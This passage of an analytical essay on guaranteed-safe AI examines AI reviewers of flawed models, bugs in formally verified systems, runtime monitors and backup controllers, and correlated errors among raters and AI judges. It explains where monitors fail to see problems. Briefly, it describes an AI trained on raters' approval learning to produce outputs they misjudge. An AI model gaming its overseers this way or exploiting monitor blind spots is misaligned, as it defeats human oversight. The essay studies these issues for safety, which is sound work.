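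The researchers put each flaw in two problems. In one, the flaw changed the numbers but the design the simulator recommended was still the best, while in the other a different design was best. A reviewer who always trusts the simulator therefore gets exactly half the problems right, as does one who spots the flaw, can't tell whether it matters, and always keeps the recommendation.

| Reviewer | Correct when the simulator's favourite was still best | Correct when another design was best |
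|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Always trusting the simulator | 100% | 0% |

The best model did very well, and newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same company. But across all thirteen models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. When the researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the code and compare it with the system's description, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112 without the instruction. It overturned more bad recommendations (59 of 87, up from 34) but kept fewer good ones (60 of 87, down from 76). Hwang and colleagues note that the instruction itself hints at a mismatch.

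Wrongly rejecting a good model is less dangerous than accepting a bad one, so a suspicious reviewer may be acceptable. The larger problem is that these reviewers had an accurate written description of the real system, which they could compare with the simulator to find what it left out. The engineers in the grid example have no such description, and if they had one, they would hardly need the AI's model.

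A second experiment tested what a reviewer can do without seeing any code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict what happens to stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies they reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and in others they lowered the predicted risk for a particular group. GPT-6 Astra could only enter patients' details into a model and read its predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

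That is a strong result, but the planted groups contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a reviewer who tried many combinations was likely to find them. A flaw that appears only during one short circuit in ten years is much harder to find this way. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed a test that had been set in advance, mostly because the effects were real but small. People who depend on such a reviewer would have to sort through all the problems it reports.

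Liu and Yang also asked the AI to list unexpected relationships in the models. It listed 601 from the unflawed models, but only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of factor pairs chosen at random. The AI had described the models faithfully, and its summaries closely reproduced their predictions, but the models had learned some noise. A reviewer who works only from a model can therefore give an accurate account of what it contains, but cannot provide evidence that it is right about the world.

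AI reviewers also vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in scientific papers, while the weakest missed nearly all errors, including blatant ones. How a model is presented may also matter. In *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026) converted simulators into a standard form that lists their assumptions, variables and mechanisms, and found that AI systems then analysed them better and made more reliable decisions.

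Human supervision still adds a lot. In the Texas grid study, two AI agents ran the simulations over 3.8 days, and the researchers later found ten errors in the agents' logs and reports. The agents' own checks had caught two, the agents had reported a third, a review of a report had revealed a fourth, and the human supervisors had caught the other six. In one case, a simulated generator really had run out of control, but the software agent had treated this as a numerical glitch. In another, a human suspected a fault because a simulation was taking days. The count doesn't show what share of errors such supervision catches, because it leaves out any errors that nobody noticed and because the same people wrote the criteria and reviewed the results.

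None of these experiments shows that models are easier to judge than actions. Omissions are hard to catch in both. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents' actions in clinical tasks. The usual automatic grader caught 91% of the faults, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Combining a rule-based checker with a majority vote of AI judges raised detection to 97%. The rules presumably helped because someone had written down which steps a safe agent must take.

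### How much of the modelling to hand over

Ammann wants narrow AI systems, trained to be very good at the modelling language, to help human experts build world models by suggesting parts of a model, proposing edits and generating counterexamples. The experts would remain the authors, and people could ideally audit all of the finished model. Ammann also requires that the AI's help not open new routes to harm.

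The evidence supports caution about letting an untrusted AI decide what goes into a world model, because reviewers are worst at finding what an author has left out. But keeping humans as the authors doesn't guarantee that they make this decision, since an expert who accepts 400 AI suggestions a day is an author in name only. And a model that people could audit offers no protection until they have audited it, which might take years if the model is a million lines long.

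Who decides what the equations must cover may matter more than who writes them. Before any AI starts work, people could list the hazards, connections between components and conditions that the model must include, and keep part of the list secret so that the AI can't write the model to fit it. The AI could then write most of the equations, because reviewers are much better at checking whether a listed item is present and correct than at thinking of what is missing. This would allow more automation than Ammann seems to have in mind, while people would still decide what the model covers, which is the hardest part to check afterwards. Neither this approach nor a model written entirely by people would protect against hazards that nobody has thought of.

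Ammann's rule also has a drawback, because it limits world models to what experts can follow. This limit is acceptable for an electrical grid, because engineers know the components, can test many of them separately, and can use a century of blackouts to list what might go wrong. But for a model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice, no profession could write a reasonably complete list of the ways the advice can go wrong, and there is no test bench for most of them. If an AI wrote that model, people would have to take its completeness largely on trust, so the dilemma remains for systems of this kind.

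## What happens when a verified system meets conditions its model left out

In practice, verified software often keeps running when conditions depart from its proof's assumptions, with nothing to indicate that the proof no longer applies. Engineers who build aircraft and robots guard against this by monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to do the same.

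### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
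| Code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had crashed |

The 11 bugs in the first row came from wrong assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. When a Verdi server restarted and couldn't open its saved data, it treated the data as nonexistent. A temporary fault, such as too many open files, could therefore make it answer as if earlier operations had never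 happened. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified program itself. The proof didn't cover memory use, and if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed.

The proofs were still valuable. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in how the systems implemented their central protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 such errors in one year. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has another that hides it, while a single bug is enough to cause a failure outside the proof. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

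Three prototypes are too few to establish how often verified systems fail this way. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that deliberately violates the assumptions, for example by duplicating packets or faking disk errors, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so that result doesn't show how well it would find new ones.

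### A key that devices installed twice

In 2017, two researchers disclosed the key-reinstallation attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Cryptographers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that outsiders can't forge its messages, and both properties held throughout the attack.

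The device installs the key when the third message arrives, then numbers its packets so that it encrypts each one differently. If the access point receives no reply, it sends the third message again. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering, so it encrypts new packets with the same key and numbers as old ones. This reuse can let an eavesdropper decrypt the packets. An attacker can cause the reinstallation by blocking the reply, and radio interference can cause it by accident.

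The proof's model left out this second installation. The model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device starts using it. Other researchers had proved the encryption itself secure, but nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure in combination.

One of the researchers found the omission while rereading familiar code to finish another paper, and wondering what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. No prover or test had exposed it. The first countermeasures also turned out to be incomplete. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presents the first formal model detailed enough to detect the attacks. Removing the countermeasures from that model makes the attacks reappear, which is good evidence that it now includes the relevant events. But its builders knew which events to include because somebody had already broken the real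 protocol.

### What the seL4 proof assumes about hardware

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, and one of the most thoroughly verified programs in existence. Its proof covers the C code and, for some processors, the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proof to apply:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
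- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for Arm processors), which deal directly with the hardware, are correct.
- The processor's caches, which hold copies of data from memory, don't affect the kernel's behaviour. This is true if the assembly code manages them correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Any other device that can write directly to memory behaves properly and never overwrites the kernel.
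- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

seL4's developers know that the last assumption is false. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. They also mention cosmic rays, which can change a value in memory at random. For the part of the proof about how the kernel itself accesses memory, they ask readers to trust that they have identified all the necessary conditions, because the proof assistant doesn't force them to.

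One defense of assumptions is that a reader who wants to trust a verified kernel can check a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is a good argument for a kernel, which runs on a computer that other engineers designed and documented, but it is weaker for an AI that manages a supply chain, because nobody has documented its surroundings.

### Two cases from 2026

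Newer verified software fails in much the same places. libcrux is a partly verified library of encryption routines from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the formal description of an encryption scheme.

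Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan disputes part of this. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published before Kobeissi's final count, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree that most of the bugs are outside that code. One was in a fallback routine that never ran on the machines Bhargavan used for testing. Bhargavan also reports that in nine years, the developers of HACL\*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found errors in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified code that accompany 135,000 lines generated from the verified source, typically on machines that the project's automatic tests didn't cover.

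The second case is lean-zip, a compression library that a Lean developer wrote with heavy use of Claude, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for data up to a size limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the application code, which is remarkable for this kind of software. But the tests did expose a way to disable the program through a part that had no specification, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The theorem concerns files that lean-zip has compressed itself, so it doesn't cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand.

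### A backup that takes over

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes several layers of protection for when a world model is wrong. A runtime monitor can switch to a backup when observations contradict the model. People can also approve the AI for a limited period only, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Ammann also suggests the black-box simplex architecture, a way of combining an AI with a backup.

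In Simplex designs, which predate the current debate about AI, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a baseline controller if continuing could lead to an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Engineers traditionally certify both the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Certification can be very hard for a machine with complicated dynamics.

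Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to certify the baseline controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) Their decision module always stores a plan that is permanently safe, meaning that the machine can follow it and then repeat its last command for ever without breaking the specification. At each step:

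1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds the commands that should follow it to keep the machine safe.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to predict where the whole sequence leads. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The decision module sends the machine the first command of the stored plan and deletes that command from the plan, unless it is the only one left.
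5. The machine moves, and the cycle starts again.

In a simple example, an AI drives a warehouse cart towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. Each command lasts one second. When the cart is 10 metres from the wall, the AI proposes another second at full speed. That would leave 6 metres, enough to stop with 2 to spare, so the decision module accepts the sequence "one second at full speed, then brake". A second later, the AI proposes the same again. This would leave only 2 metres, so the module rejects the proposal and follows the stored plan to brake, which stops the cart 2 metres from the wall.

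The module only had to establish that the cart could still recover after the AI's next command, so it never had to predict what the AI would do after that. The advanced controller has to be checked for recoverability over as few as two steps, which Ammann sees as an answer to critics who say that guarantees will only ever cover short periods. But the backup plan has to be safe indefinitely, which is easy for a cart that can stop and much harder for a machine that can't.

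Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the decision module is correct and starts with a permanently safe plan, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. The module replaces a permanently safe plan only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has one to follow. If a controller crashes or a calculation takes too long, the module uses the stored plan.

In simulated tests of the design, F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle. With three aircraft, an unverified neural network meant to prevent collisions let two come within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near miss. When the decision module was set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. The margin can be this thin because the module intervenes as little as possible and the simulated aircraft behave exactly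 as its model predicts. With real aircraft, a prediction error of one foot could break the 1,500-foot rule, although the aircraft would still be far from a near miss.

### A wet floor

Black-box simplex protects against a bad controller, but its theorem assumes that the model of the machine is correct. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that conventional control theory relies on the same assumption.

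Suppose somebody has spilled water near the wall, and the cart now slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It needs 8 metres to stop, but the decision module still uses 4 metres in its calculations. The cart starts braking 6 metres from the wall, as before, and hits it at 2 metres per second, even though every component did what its designers intended.

Comparing observations with predictions is a separate job, and it doesn't save the cart either. While the cart rolls at a steady speed, its sensor readings are the same on a wet floor as on a dry one. The first mismatch appears after a second of braking, when the model predicts a speed of 2 metres per second and the sensor reads 3. By then the cart is 2.5 metres from the wall and needs 4.5 metres to stop. Switching to the backup doesn't help, because the backup is to brake and the cart is already braking.

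The designers could have allowed for any braking rate between 1 and 2. The decision module would then start braking at 10 metres, and the cart would stop in time even on the wet floor. Mehmood and colleagues handle sensor noise and disturbances this way, by checking a range of possible states, which takes about two milliseconds for seven simulated robots. But using a range makes the model a sound over-approximation only if somebody thought of slippery floors or happened to choose a range wide enough to include them.

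A monitor does better when the mismatch appears early and the danger develops slowly. If it is 30 degrees outside and the thermostat's room is at 23 with the heater off, the original model predicts that the room will cool by 4.6 degrees an hour (taking hours as its unit of time), but the room actually warms by 1.4 degrees an hour. A monitor could detect this within minutes, while the room would take over an hour and a half to pass 25 degrees. The great attraction of monitoring is that it can reveal a problem nobody predicted, such as the hot weather here, even when no one knows the cause.

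### What a monitor can't catch

A monitor can raise an alarm only about what it measures, so one that watches only temperature will never react to humidity. In the Wi-Fi attack, a monitor that checked whether handshakes succeeded would have found nothing unusual, because they did succeed. To catch the attack, it would have had to record packet numbers and detect when they restarted, but people who thought to do that would probably have included packet numbers in the proof's model too.

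Some harm also happens before any alarm can sound. When the five data centres in the earlier grid example disconnect together, the surge in frequency that the specification forbids is also the first observation to contradict the model. Other harm is irreversible however soon the alarm comes. An eavesdropper who has decrypted a message keeps it after the network switches to a safer protocol. Mehmood and colleagues note that even a traditional decision module can't just check whether the next state is safe, because a moving machine has inertia and by then it may be too late to act. A module with a known model can check further ahead, but an unknown error in the model makes it unclear how far ahead is enough.

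A timely alarm does little good without a safe fallback. On the 30-degree day, the thermostat's backup can turn the heater off, but the heater is already off. Unless the room has a cooler, the monitor can only alert a person. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an AI that balances an electrical grid can't safely just stop. Approval for a limited period has the same weakness, because the system needs a safe fallback when the period ends.

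The monitor may also depend on the assumption it is supposed to check. The cart's decision module predicts with the dry-floor model, so it approves commands that are dangerous on a wet floor. Engineers can build the monitor on different assumptions, but these may conflict with the rest of the system. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that monitors, planners and safety arguments may each encode a different idea of uncertainty or acceptable risk, and that keeping them consistent gets harder as systems become more adaptive. A monitor can also fail silently, like the IronFleet tool that reported success when its prover had crashed. Operators need to test the monitor with deliberate faults to find out whether it is still working when it raises no alarms.

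### Choosing variables, limits and safe states

People can't monitor every variable, so they have to choose which ones to watch. The connections between verified and unverified parts are probably a good place to start, because most of the wrong assumptions behind the failures in this section were there. There is no comparably short list of connections to check for an AI that acts on society.

Designers also have to decide how large a mismatch between the model's predictions and the sensor readings should trigger the backup. Suppose a thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees low. The monitor has only that faulty reading, but it can still detect the fault. The room is warmer than the reading shows, so it loses heat faster, and the reading falls 0.6 degrees an hour faster than the model predicts. An alarm limit of 0.5 degrees an hour would catch this, but a limit of 1 would miss it. An open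 window might also exceed the 0.5 limit, though, and each false alarm hands control to the backup unnecessarily. A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, there will be almost one a day on average. Operators who get tired of false alarms will want to raise the limit, and somebody has to judge how much danger would then go undetected.

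The third choice is what counts as a safe state. In Mehmood's simulation, the initial backup plan has every aircraft flying in circles forever, which counts as permanently safe because the model has no variable for fuel. Elsewhere, the paper describes circling as a way to gain time until people can intervene. Many fallbacks are similarly safe only for a while, and only if somebody is available who can take over. If an AI has run a power grid for ten years and the operators who used to run it have left, handing control back to people may no longer be safe, even though the backup procedure hasn't changed.

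## How one shared error compares with many separate errors

If neither a monitor nor a person catches an error in a specification or world model, it can affect every decision made under it. This seems a serious drawback of guaranteed-safe AI, but raters who judge each of an AI's actions have far more chances to be wrong, and their mistakes are less independent than they appear.

### Similar averages, different risks

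Suppose five people judge every action an AI proposes, and the majority decides. Each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%. Now suppose a specification replaces the raters. It has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong, and without the flaw every decision is right.

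| Over 1,000 decisions | Five raters | One specification |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 8.6 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.02% | 99% |
| Chance of 3 to 15 failures | 98% | 0% |
| Chance that every decision fails | Practically 0% | 1% |

The risks are very different even though the averages are close. If a single failure is catastrophic and irreversible, such as the release of a pathogen, later failures hardly matter. The raters will almost certainly cause the catastrophe, while the specification has a 1% chance of causing it. Even a specification with a one-in-five chance of such a flaw, roughly the worst error rate in the audits of formal mathematics, would be safer than the raters for more than about 25 decisions.

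The specification also does better if people can survive the failures, notice them and correct the cause. If they find and fix the flaw after 20 failures, the average number of failures drops from 10 to 0.2. The raters' independent errors have no common cause to fix, so correcting one doesn't prevent others.

A shared error in the specification is worse than the raters' separate errors when a few failures are bearable, a thousand are not, and all the failures happen before anyone can react. A country can cope if nine of its 1,000 hospitals lose power on the same day, but not if all of them do. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the specification's expected harm is about 120 times the raters'. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that many parts or uses fail together from one shared cause, and they fear it because having many copies of something doesn't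 protect against it.

### Why separate checkers fail together

The figure of 0.86% depends on the raters making their mistakes independently, which they may not do even if they never talk to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their argument works for any kind of checker.

Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of case *x*, meaning the share of all the checkers one might have chosen that get this case wrong. Pick two checkers at random, without letting either influence the other. On a given case *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². To get the overall probabilities, average over all the cases that come up (E stands for this average):

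- One checker fails with probability E[θ].
- Both fail together with probability E[θ²].

If failures were independent, the second number would be E[θ]². The difference, E[θ²] − E[θ]², is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every case is equally difficult. So if some cases are harder than others, checkers chosen independently will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

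The effect can be large. If two checkers each fail half the time on the same hardest 2% of cases and never otherwise, each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would fail together in 0.01% of cases. Because they share the same hard cases, they fail together in 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often.

Voting can be useless in this situation. If half of all checkers get a case wrong, a majority vote of five is also wrong half the time, and so is a majority vote of 501. Suppose the five raters' 10% error rate comes entirely from the hardest 20% of cases, on which each rater is wrong half the time. The majority then fails 100 times in 1,000 decisions instead of 8.6, as often as a single rater. If 60% of checkers got the hard cases wrong, adding voters would make the result worse.

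Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder example, in which no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail and an average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if the programs failed independently, but it takes 17 in this model. The researchers made up the difficulty levels because nobody had measured any.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

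Engineers cared about this because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can together be very reliable.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs.

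If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found that all of these common faults occurred at both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees.

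The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially its co-inventor Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that the student programmers had tested their programs too little, and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published, although the critics' test inputs may have been harder. The experiment the critics used as their main counterexample found few identical faults, but it apparently never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures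 weren't independent. Years later, another critic, Michael Lyu, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

The critics may be right that a better process produces fewer shared faults, but an experiment would be needed to show it. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics suggested. They concluded only that failures were not independent for this one task, and they never said that voting is worthless. Voting among three of their programs cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in a million.

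Programs written by AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents from several companies. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million runs. But on 429 inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked whether any circle of a given size could contain them.

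Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the individual errors and left what looks like one shared block of errors. This resembles the outcome for the single specification in the table, which usually causes no failures but sometimes causes the whole block.

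A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve language models on 224 more ordinary programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

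### Raters and AI judges share their mistakes

Output evaluation also has common-mode failures, in which several evaluators are wrong on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

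A formula from survey statistics converts such results into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges contain about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many judges with this correlation one adds, the number can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

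People share errors as well, though apparently less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 between the labellers' errors. The estimate is rough because it treats the labellers as interchangeable and counts people as wrong whenever they disagree with the majority. But it fits other evidence, such as Siu and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants leaned towards accepting faulty specifications.

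Correlation between raters' errors makes wrong majorities more common. If the difficulty of cases varies smoothly (following a beta distribution), five raters who are each wrong 10% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reach about 29 wrong majorities in 1,000 decisions. With the AI judges' correlation of 0.39, they reach about 74. Both figures are well above the specification's average of 10.

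In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three strong judges from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

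Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in *n* cases, and do so independently, they both fail on the same case at most once in *n*² cases. One of their examples is a group of different AI models that look for malicious inputs. But the measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest that current models don't fail independently. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. The 2026 study *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

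Unlike the errors from a faulty specification, the wrong majority judgments of raters who share a blind spot are scattered over many decisions, because hard cases come up only occasionally. But if one kind of hard case suddenly becomes common, the errors cluster. An AI trained on the raters' approval can cause this by learning to produce the kind of output they misjudge, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did. The blind spot then has much the same effect as a flaw in a specification, although it isn't written down anywhere.

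### Errors that build up over time

A world model that was right last year can become wrong, for instance when a new data centre connects to the grid. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues applies here if ε is the highest chance of a new error at each step. With ε = 0.0001, people can be 99% confident in the model over 100 steps, 90% over 1,000, and 37% over 10,000, which an AI that acts once a minute takes in about a week.

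The 37% is a lower limit on the chance that the plan is safe. The actual chance may be higher, because a model can be wrong about something that never affects the AI's decisions. But a bound this weak is no use to anyone who needs a guarantee. Keeping 99% confidence for 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

How fast confidence falls depends on whether the errors at different steps are related. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.0001 per step, but only because there is a 0.01% chance that the model is wrong from the start and stays wrong. Confidence then stays at 99.99% however long the AI runs. If even one failure is unacceptable, it is better for errors to share a single cause, which is also why the specification did better than the raters on irreversible harm.

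Real models have both kinds of error. An engineer who leaves out a hazard creates a lasting error, while changes in equipment, laws and people's habits create new errors later. Careful review before the AI starts can reduce the first kind but can't do much about the second. Rechecking the model every 100 steps limits how long a new error goes unnoticed, but it doesn't make the error less likely, and 100 steps may be long enough for it to cause harm.

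### Whether separate authors restore independence

If one specification is a single point of failure, several teams could each write one. Knight and Leveson mention two early projects that did something similar. In one, researchers compared two independent formal specifications mathematically and found faults before anyone had written a program. The other used three specifications, each in a different language, but the same person wrote all of them, so they were independent only in form.

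The argument about difficulty applies to authors too. Some hazards are easy to overlook, and teams that know the same things will tend to overlook the same ones. Sharing instructions may make this worse. According to Shape of Code, people often blame the common specification for the shared mistakes in N-version experiments, but no published study seems to test this. The existing evidence is mixed. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity caused any of their common faults, while Ron and colleagues traced some of theirs, though not the most frequent ones, to an ambiguous passage about angles.

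How the verifier combines the specifications matters as much as who writes them. Suppose that on the hardest 2% of dangerous actions, half of the specifications that teams might write would wrongly permit the action. A majority vote among five specifications would let through 1% of dangerous actions, the same as one specification alone. If the verifier instead requires all five to permit an action, only 0.02 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06%, get through. Human raters could use the same rule. However, the rule can also block more safe actions. If each specification rejects 2% of safe actions, the five together may reject as many as 10%.

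Superficial differences between authors don't seem to make their errors much more independent. The experiment by Ron and colleagues included 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each model family, the panel's effective number of votes fell slightly.

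Larger differences between judges reduce error correlation more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong judges and much weaker ones, compared with over 0.4 among the strong judges. A panel of six strong and five weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the six strong judges alone. But independence helps only if the judges are accurate enough. The three best judges still had a more accurate majority (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%), because the weak judges add many errors of their own.

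For safety specifications, this suggests choosing authors with different expertise. A team of grid engineers and a team of accident investigators would probably miss fewer of the same hazards than two teams of grid engineers. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by analysing how their components could fail together and changing the design to prevent it. Two specification teams could likewise start by listing the assumptions they share.

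Formal specifications are also easier to compare than opinions, because software can search for an action that one team's specification permits and another's forbids. Raters can compare their verdicts only on cases they have already seen. If the software finds such an action, either one of the specifications is wrong or the teams want different things. A single specification can't be checked this way. A split vote among raters is also a good reason to look at a case again, since Kohli's judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not.

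### What one repair gains

A correction to a shared specification spreads as widely as an error in it. In the example of the flaw noticed after 20 failures, one repair prevents the other 980 and also benefits every other site that uses the specification. By comparison, replacing one of the five independent raters with someone who never makes a mistake would only reduce wrong majorities from 8.6 to 3.7 per 1,000 decisions.

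If many raters make the same mistake because their instructions are unclear, one change to the instructions may fix it. Similarly, an operator can update an AI judge's prompt everywhere at once. But a flaw in a specification is easier to locate than a habit of thought that thousands of raters share, and a prover can check that the corrected specification forbids the failure.

Repairing a shared specification takes as long as updating every system that uses it. A proof that a system meets the old specification doesn't show that it meets the new one, so each system needs a new proof, and some will turn out not to comply. Operators then have to choose between switching those systems off and running them under a specification they know to be faulty, and neither is safe for a power grid or a hospital.

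A repair can also introduce a new flaw, which then reaches every site at once. Operators can reduce this danger by trying the new version at a few sites first. If they start with 20 of 1,000 sites and wait long enough for a flaw to show, a bad repair causes 20 failures instead of 1,000. The delay leaves the other 980 sites exposed to the old flaw, so somebody has to judge which danger is greater. A trial also won't catch a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, and it doesn't help if the first failure does irreversible harm.

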